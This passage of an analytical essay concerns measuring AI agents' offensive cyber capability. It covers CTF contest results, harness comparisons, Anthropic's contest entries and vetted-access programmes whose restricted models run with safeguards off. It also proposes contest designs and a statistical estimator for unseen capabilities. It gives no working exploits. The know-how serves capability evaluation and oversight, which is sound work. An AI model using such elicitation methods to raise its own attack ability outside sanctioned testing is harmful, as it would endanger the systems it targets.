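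Results also improved. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, compared with two in 2024 and three in 2025. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, down from 26.1 hours two years earlier. Hack The Box warns that the challenges and competitors also changed, and that the agents may not have caused the stronger results. Good teams may have adopted agents first. Agent accounts are also a poor measure of AI use, because about half were never active and anyone could paste a challenge into a chatbot without one.

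The change at picoCTF was more abrupt. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of data from the contest, which their institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs. In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so they were ranked by speed alone. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to five minutes in 2026. The platform doesn't record which tools people used, but Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause.

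Such a change would badly distort a time horizon based on first solves. A model that could just manage a typical hard picoCTF challenge would have had a horizon of about 40 minutes in 2025 and five minutes in 2026, although its ability had not changed and the challenges might be no easier. First-solve times had already been falling for years. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) finds that, across 423 Hack The Box machines released between 2017 and 2025, the time to the first complete solve fell by about 16% a year. Differences between machines were far larger than this trend. The decline began before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only reason for it.

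Some experienced players think open contests no longer measure human skill. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) argues that agents now handle the easy and medium challenges, so a team's place depends on how well it automates those challenges and how many tokens it can afford. Its writer played for TheHackersCrew, a top-ranked international team. OtterSec, which sponsors and organises contests, likewise thinks leaderboards increasingly measure token budgets.

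BSidesSF 2026 fits this description. A tester at Include Security reports that 16 teams solved every challenge and that the top ten had fully automated the process. The tester came fifth in 2025 playing alone, and estimates that the same unaided approach would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

Hack The Box takes the opposite view in *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026), arguing that contests are becoming tests of how well people and AI work together, which is how security teams will work. Its example is a UK contest for financial companies in April 2026. The two winners, one experienced in machine learning and the other in breaking into systems, directed several agents. The top two teams solved 74 of 76 challenges, and one hard challenge went unsolved.

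Hack The Box takes the unsolved challenge as a sign that human judgement still matters. But a two-person team solving 74 of 76 challenges fits the critics' account equally well, and Hack The Box has a commercial interest because it sells these events. The example supports its narrower point that a contest can usefully compare teams of people and agents, but it doesn't show how an agent compares with people working alone.

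For that purpose, organisers need at least some contests without AI. The Swiss university EPFL banned it completely at the 2026 final of LakeCTF, which brought ten teams to the campus for one day (EPFL, 2026). Scores ranged from 657 to 1,843 points, so the contest still separated the teams clearly. Supervising people in a room is also much easier than policing an open online event. But ten strong teams can't represent ordinary players, and an AI could not attempt every challenge, because one required fishing a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with string.

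### Four agents on a university contest's challenges

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. The researchers, from William & Mary and IBM, ran AI agents on the same 17 new challenges that students attempted during a 24-hour campus contest. They tested four harnesses with three Claude models. Each combination had up to three attempts per challenge, with a fixed spending limit for each attempt ($3, $5 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

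| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Because the challenges and the number of attempts stayed the same, a reader can compare harnesses down each column. Sonnet 4.5's score ranged from 3 to 12 depending on the harness, while the score of the weaker Haiku 3.5 hardly changed. The two low-scoring harnesses restricted the models to certain tools, whereas the other two let them run commands freely and install what they needed. Comparisons between models are slightly less reliable because the spending limits differed.

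The best combination, the proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5, earned 4,900 points and would have come second in the contest. Its developers then gave it occasional help with the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two more. That would have put it first, with 5,700 points. In one case, a person told the agent to stop trying to open a program that needed a screen and to study its code instead. The occasional help added 800 points, so autonomous and assisted scores are not comparable.

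Some figures in the study by Tang and colleagues are inconsistent. They give the cost of the best run as $96.32 in one place and $95.32 in another. The costs they list by category add up to about $95.30, so the lower figure is probably right. They also say the agent needed roughly four hours, but the average times by category add up to almost 15 hours for all 17 challenges. The four-hour figure may leave out much of the time spent on challenges the agent never solved.

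The human comparison has the same weakness as other contests in 2026. The researchers gave the students who joined the study an AI assistant that offered the same Claude models, and the students increasingly handed whole challenges to it. Second place therefore ranks autonomous agents against a field that included AI-assisted people.

The design is still easier to repeat than an open contest. The researchers converted each challenge into a standard format, released their logs and planned to release the challenges, so others could run a new model under the same limits. Outsiders couldn't rerun the best agent because its harness is proprietary, but anyone can use Claude Code, which solved only one fewer challenge. IBM also lists the study as *From Assistance to Autonomy*, so anyone collecting results could count it twice by mistake.

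### What every event should publish

Hack The Box suggests asking entrants whether they relied on AI, how many wrong flags they submitted and how much they spent on tokens. Comparing results between events requires more than this. Every event should publish:

- the number of teams that registered, attempted a challenge and solved at least one, with human and AI entries counted separately
- each agent's exact model version and harness
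- the token budget, the tokens used, the time limit and the number of attempts, including failures
- any help people gave the agents, and any AI the human teams could use
- the challenges each entrant attempted and solved, with times and wrong flags
- how the organiser measured human solving times, and which players it included
- the date when solutions became public, and whether anyone can rerun the challenges

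## Using both methods and deciding when to stop

Anthropic has already combined the two methods in part. During 2025 its staff entered Claude in seven hacking contests designed mainly for people, so outsiders set the tasks and insiders did the elicitation. Two of the seven belonged to the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), where teams keep a network running while the organisers attack it. Anthropic reported these results:

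| Contest in 2025 | Challenges solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC western qualifier, February | defensive | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF, March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans, March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| CCDC western regional, March | defensive | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | 0 | – |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | 0 | – |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies, June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

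### What Anthropic learned from the contests

Claude's results ranged from the top 3% at picoCTF to no solves in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests of the year. The zeros are less informative than they look, since about 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing. An agent that fails everything might need only one good tool to get its first solve, or it might be several years away. Anthropic learned more from contests of medium difficulty.

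At Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, then solved only two more over the next two days. At AI vs. Humans, it solved 16 challenges in its first 20 minutes and only three after that, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). If the agent kept working throughout the Airbnb contest, its running time doubled more than five times after the first hour for only two more solves. Running it for longer would probably have helped little, so Anthropic needed better tools or a better model.

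Claude's picoCTF results suggest that its tools mattered a lot. It made its slowest progress when a researcher pasted challenges into the Claude.ai chat window, and did far better when it could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking programs. Anthropic switched between the two during the contest, so the difficulty of the remaining challenges may explain some of the difference. In the first CCDC event, staff accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. They replaced it with a more robust one for the regional round, where Claude managed a network of many machines more coherently.

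A private test might also have exposed the outdated tool, but it would probably not have included the animation of fish, drawn in text characters, that one server at the CCDC regional played whenever anyone logged in. The fish filled Claude's working memory, and the harness summarised them for a fresh copy of Claude, which forgot that it had been trying to log in. Claude never got into that server. People who build their own test range include only the obstacles they can think of, and nobody at Anthropic would have thought of this one. Limiting the length of each output would fix the problem, but too tight a limit had hidden GPT-4o's ability on InterCode-CTF.

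The hardest human contests remain useful for this purpose because agents have not yet solved everything in them. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that AI could not solve most challenges at DEF CON or hxp, another elite contest, without human help, although it had apparently solved hxp's cryptography challenges the previous December. The Astra models have been released since then and may do better.

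Anthropic's entries used other people's tasks but not their methods, because its own staff built every harness. To use outsiders' methods too, a developer has to let outsiders work on its model.

### A procedure for combining them

Suppose a developer has 120 private tasks of a similar kind and divides them at random into 20 for development, 60 for the contest and 40 for a later check. Without random division, a difference in difficulty between the sets could be mistaken for a difference between agents. Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit*, a 2026 contest for hacking agents, did part of this by releasing some of its tasks to entrants as a development set and holding back the rest.

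The in-house team builds its harness on the 20 development tasks and then runs it on the 60 contest tasks. It should use whatever methods are already public, so that the sponsor doesn't pay outsiders for them later. Include Security describes a consistently fast CTF team that runs several models in parallel. A small model solves the easiest challenges while a slower one works on the hard ones, and a coordinator passes useful discoveries to any agent that gets stuck.

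The team can set its token budget by comparing the cost of another solve with the prize it would otherwise offer. At the average cost that AISI reported, one run at each of the 60 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens costs about $600. If each doubling of the limit also doubles the cost and adds 5.4 percentage points to the success rate, as in AISI's example, the extra solves cost:

| Token limit raised to | Extra cost | Extra solves | Cost per extra solve |
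|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $600 | 3.2 | $185 |
| 200 million | $1,200 | 3.2 | $370 |
| 400 million | $2,400 | 3.2 | $740 |

With a prize of $500 per task, the team should increase its token use to 200 million, recalculating from its own results after each doubling, and then open the contest.

Suppose the baseline solves 40 of the 60 tasks. The sponsor then offers $500 for each of the remaining 20, to be shared if several entrants solve the same one. Prizes can't total more than $10,000, and an entrant with an unusual method earns more than one who does what everyone else does. A few of the 40 solved tasks should stay in the contest without a prize, because an agent that fails all of them probably has a technical fault.

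The baseline agent will have failed some of the 20 unsolved tasks through bad luck. If it solves a task in 30% of attempts, it will fail three times in a row 34% of the time. An outsider who then solves the task has earned the prize but may not have found a better method. To check, the organiser can give the baseline agent as many further attempts at the task as the entrants made in total. Only the tasks it still fails are good evidence that the outsiders contributed something new.

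The organiser can also offer its baseline as a starting point, as CSAW does. If an entrant changes only a few parts of a known harness, the organiser can much more easily find out which change produced the extra solves.

After the contest, the organiser runs the winning harness and the baseline on the 40 tasks that nobody has seen, with the same token budget. This is simple if entrants upload working agents, as they did at the 2026 iCTF, a contest for school and university teams (Shellphish's *iCTF 2026 Slides*). Only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails help show which is better. If the winner alone solves six and the baseline alone solves two, two equally good agents would produce a gap that large about 29% of the time. If the split is ten to one, the chance is about 1%.

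The developer can then update its estimate. The number of contest tasks that at least one agent solved is the new lower bound on latent capability for that set, and the better harness's average on the 40 fresh tasks indicates how reliably an attacker could use that capability. That harness becomes the baseline for the next model. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to judge cyber thresholds on several evaluations together, since a single result is unlikely to be conclusive. The contest should therefore add to the developer's other evidence.

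A contest takes weeks, and a developer may not want to give strangers access to an unreleased model, so it can run the contest on its latest public model and then use the winning harness on the unreleased one. Because a harness that helps one model can hurt another, the in-house team should also run its old harness on the unreleased model and keep whichever harness does better on each task.

### Vetted access for dangerous models

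Even public models now have safeguards that would interfere with a contest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complete requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% when used through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Many CTF challenges would look less alarming than these requests and trigger fewer refusals, but probably still some.

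OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber refuse less and also gave it extra training on hacking tasks. It was better than the standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning known flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns, though its lead was smaller at 600. A contest that used GPT-5.6-Cyber would therefore reveal little about the exact ability of GPT-5.6 Sol.

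The access rules don't suit contests either. OpenAI tells Daybreak users not to enable it for third parties, so an organiser could not lend its account to entrants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Penetration testing and exploit development require Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations, for up to 75 people each. They must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. By default, approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and the rules do not mention competitions.

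These conditions would exclude some of the most useful entrants so far, such as the builder of imperturbable, who entered AI vs. Humans as an individual. A contest on a restricted model would need a special arrangement with the developer. Anthropic has shown some willingness to make one, since its *Expanding Project Glasswing* named safety testers among the groups that should get the company's restricted models next.

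A developer could keep a standing group of vetted teams for this. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance is similar. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes it as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. Five or ten such teams, working separately on the same tasks, would bring more variety than one commissioned evaluator. But a developer that chooses the teams can choose undemanding ones, so a public institute such as AISI could make the selection instead. It should favour teams whose methods differ over teams with the best records.

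Entrants could also take part without access to the restricted model. They would build a harness on a public model and upload it, and the developer would run it with the restricted model, safeguards off, inside a closed network. The developer would send back scores and a description of what went wrong, with working attacks removed. Entrants couldn't watch the model and adapt to how it behaves, which is a large part of elicitation, so the developer should allow several rounds of submissions. Individuals could enter under this arrangement, since nobody outside the company would get access to anything dangerous.

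### When one method is enough

A developer should work alone while its success rate still rises as the token budget grows. It has little choice but to do so when the release decision is days away, or when the test is a search for unreported flaws in real products. A contest also adds little on a target where an agent already succeeds in every run, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

An open competition can be used on its own when the organiser has no special relationship with the developer. A government, for example, can find out what a foreign company's open-weight model can do without the company's help. But the results come after release, when nobody can withdraw the model, so a company planning to publish weights has more reason than most to let vetted outside teams test them first.

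When a model is already public behind an interface, outsiders are worth paying for if the in-house team's last several changes to the harness made no difference but the model still fails tasks that seem within its reach.

### Estimating what more entrants would find

A developer could stop once its effort matches what the attackers it is worried about could manage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's commitment to scale its elicitation effort to those attackers' resources. The assessment scores this commitment at 75% and asks the company to state what resources it assumes they have. The rule is hard to apply without that figure, and if the attacker is a state agency, the developer might never reach the point where it can stop.

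The contest's own results offer another check. Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. If they saw many species only once, there are probably others that they did not see at all. The statistician Anne Chao turned this into a formula. Applied to a contest, let *Q*₁ be the number of tasks that exactly one entrant solved and *Q*₂ the number that exactly two solved. The estimated number of tasks that nobody solved, but that similar entrants could solve, is

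*Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂)

If six tasks were each solved by only one entrant and three by exactly two, the estimate is 6² / (2 × 3) = 6 further tasks.

The formula gives a lower bound on average. Suppose a randomly chosen entrant solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and *n* entrants work independently. The expected numbers of tasks with no solves, one solve and two solves are

E(*Q*₀) = Σ (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

E(*Q*₁) = Σ *n* *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

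E(*Q*₂) = Σ ½ *n*(*n* − 1) *pᵢ*² (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻²

where the sums run over the tasks that such entrants have some chance of solving. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then implies

E(*Q*₀) ≥ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × E(*Q*₁)² / (2E(*Q*₂))

With ten entrants, the factor at the front lowers the estimate from 6 to 5.4. The two sides are equal only when all the tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the hardest are much more likely to go unsolved than to be solved by exactly one entrant, so the true number tends to be higher than the estimate. *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, notes that the estimate is unbiased if the undetected items and those detected once are about equally easy to find.

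Researchers have used Chao's formula far outside ecology. *Saved in translation* applies it to medieval literature, on the view that a reliable lower bound is worth more than an inaccurate best guess. The nearest precedent in AI, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025), uses a related method. The researchers repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems, then used how often each theorem came up to estimate how many more the models knew. ChatGPT-4o named 702, and the estimated total was 1,189. Nobody seems to have applied Chao's formula to the tasks solved in a hacking contest, so this suggested use still needs testing.

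With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval, calculated as in *Estimating the Richness of a Population* (Eren, Chao and colleagues, 2012), runs from about 1 to 34 further tasks. If the contest had only 20 unsolved tasks, any value above 20 is impossible. Eren and colleagues had the same problem with stone tools, which could fall into at most 108 classes, and derived an interval that stays within such a limit.

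Contests can also break the formula's assumptions. Entrants who share a harness tend to solve the same tasks, which turns single solves into double ones. If three of the six single solves became double, the estimate would drop from 6 to 0.75, and the organiser would stop too early. Two wrongly credited single solves, perhaps from a leaked flag or a human hint, would instead raise the estimate from 6 to almost 11. The organiser should therefore check the transcripts of all single solves before using the formula, and see which team made each one. If one outstanding team made all six, another ordinary entrant would probably add nothing.

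AI vs. Humans shows that the estimate can miss tasks that a different kind of entrant could solve. At least four agents solved each of the 19 tasks that any agent solved, so *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ were both zero. The formula for that case, *Q*₁(*Q*₁ − 1)/2, gives an estimate of zero further tasks, but Anthropic reports that about 14% of the participating human teams solved the one task that every agent missed. A low estimate is therefore a reason to stop inviting similar entrants, and perhaps to look for different ones.

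A simpler figure, *Q*₁/*n*, helps with deciding whether to add another entrant. It is the average number of tasks that the union of solves would lose if one of the *n* entrants were removed at random. Another entrant from the same field should add about that many or slightly fewer. With six single solves among ten entrants, that is 0.6 of a task. If each extra entrant costs the sponsor $1,000 in credits and staff time, each new solve costs at least about $1,700, and the sponsor can judge whether that is worth paying. An in-house team can do the same calculation with its harnesses as the entrants.

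### An experiment that would settle the argument

No published study appears to have given the same model, tasks and total budget to an in-house team and to outside teams working separately. Tang and colleagues came closest by running four harnesses with the same models on new challenges, but they ran all the agents themselves and did not equalise the cost of building each harness. AI Village's *HalCTF*, an agent contest at the 2026 DEF CON conference, aimed to remove the advantage of expensive hardware, but not the advantage of spending more on labour.

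A fair experiment would need at least three groups with equal budgets, say $240,000 each including labour: the developer's own team, a single outside company, and eight outside teams sharing the money. If the experiment compared only the developer's team with the eight outside teams, a win for the eight could mean either that many teams are better than one or that any outsider would have noticed what the developer missed. XBOW's results with GPT-5 fit both explanations equally well.

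Dividing the money limits how long each team can work, and the experiment should keep that limit. Each of the eight teams would have $30,000, enough for 300 hours of work at $100 an hour with nothing left for computing. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours. If hidden ability usually takes one long effort to find, the eight teams should do worse than the in-house team.

All groups would work on the same development tasks until a fixed date and then hand their agents to a neutral evaluator, who would run them on hidden tasks. Each group would get eight attempts per task with the same token limit. The eight teams would have one attempt each, while the other groups could divide theirs among as many harnesses as they liked. This would stop the crowd from winning merely by making more attempts.

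The developer's staff might search harder than usual if they knew they would be compared with outsiders. The evaluator should therefore also run the harness the developer used for its last release decision, which represents its normal practice.

The hidden set of tasks has to be large. If, out of 100 tasks, the crowd solved 20 that the in-house team missed and the in-house team solved 10 that the crowd missed, two equally good groups would produce a gap at least that wide about 10% of the time. With twice as many tasks and the same proportions, that chance falls to about 1%. The result would still describe only one developer's staff and one set of outsiders, so several developers would have to repeat the experiment before anyone could generalise from it.
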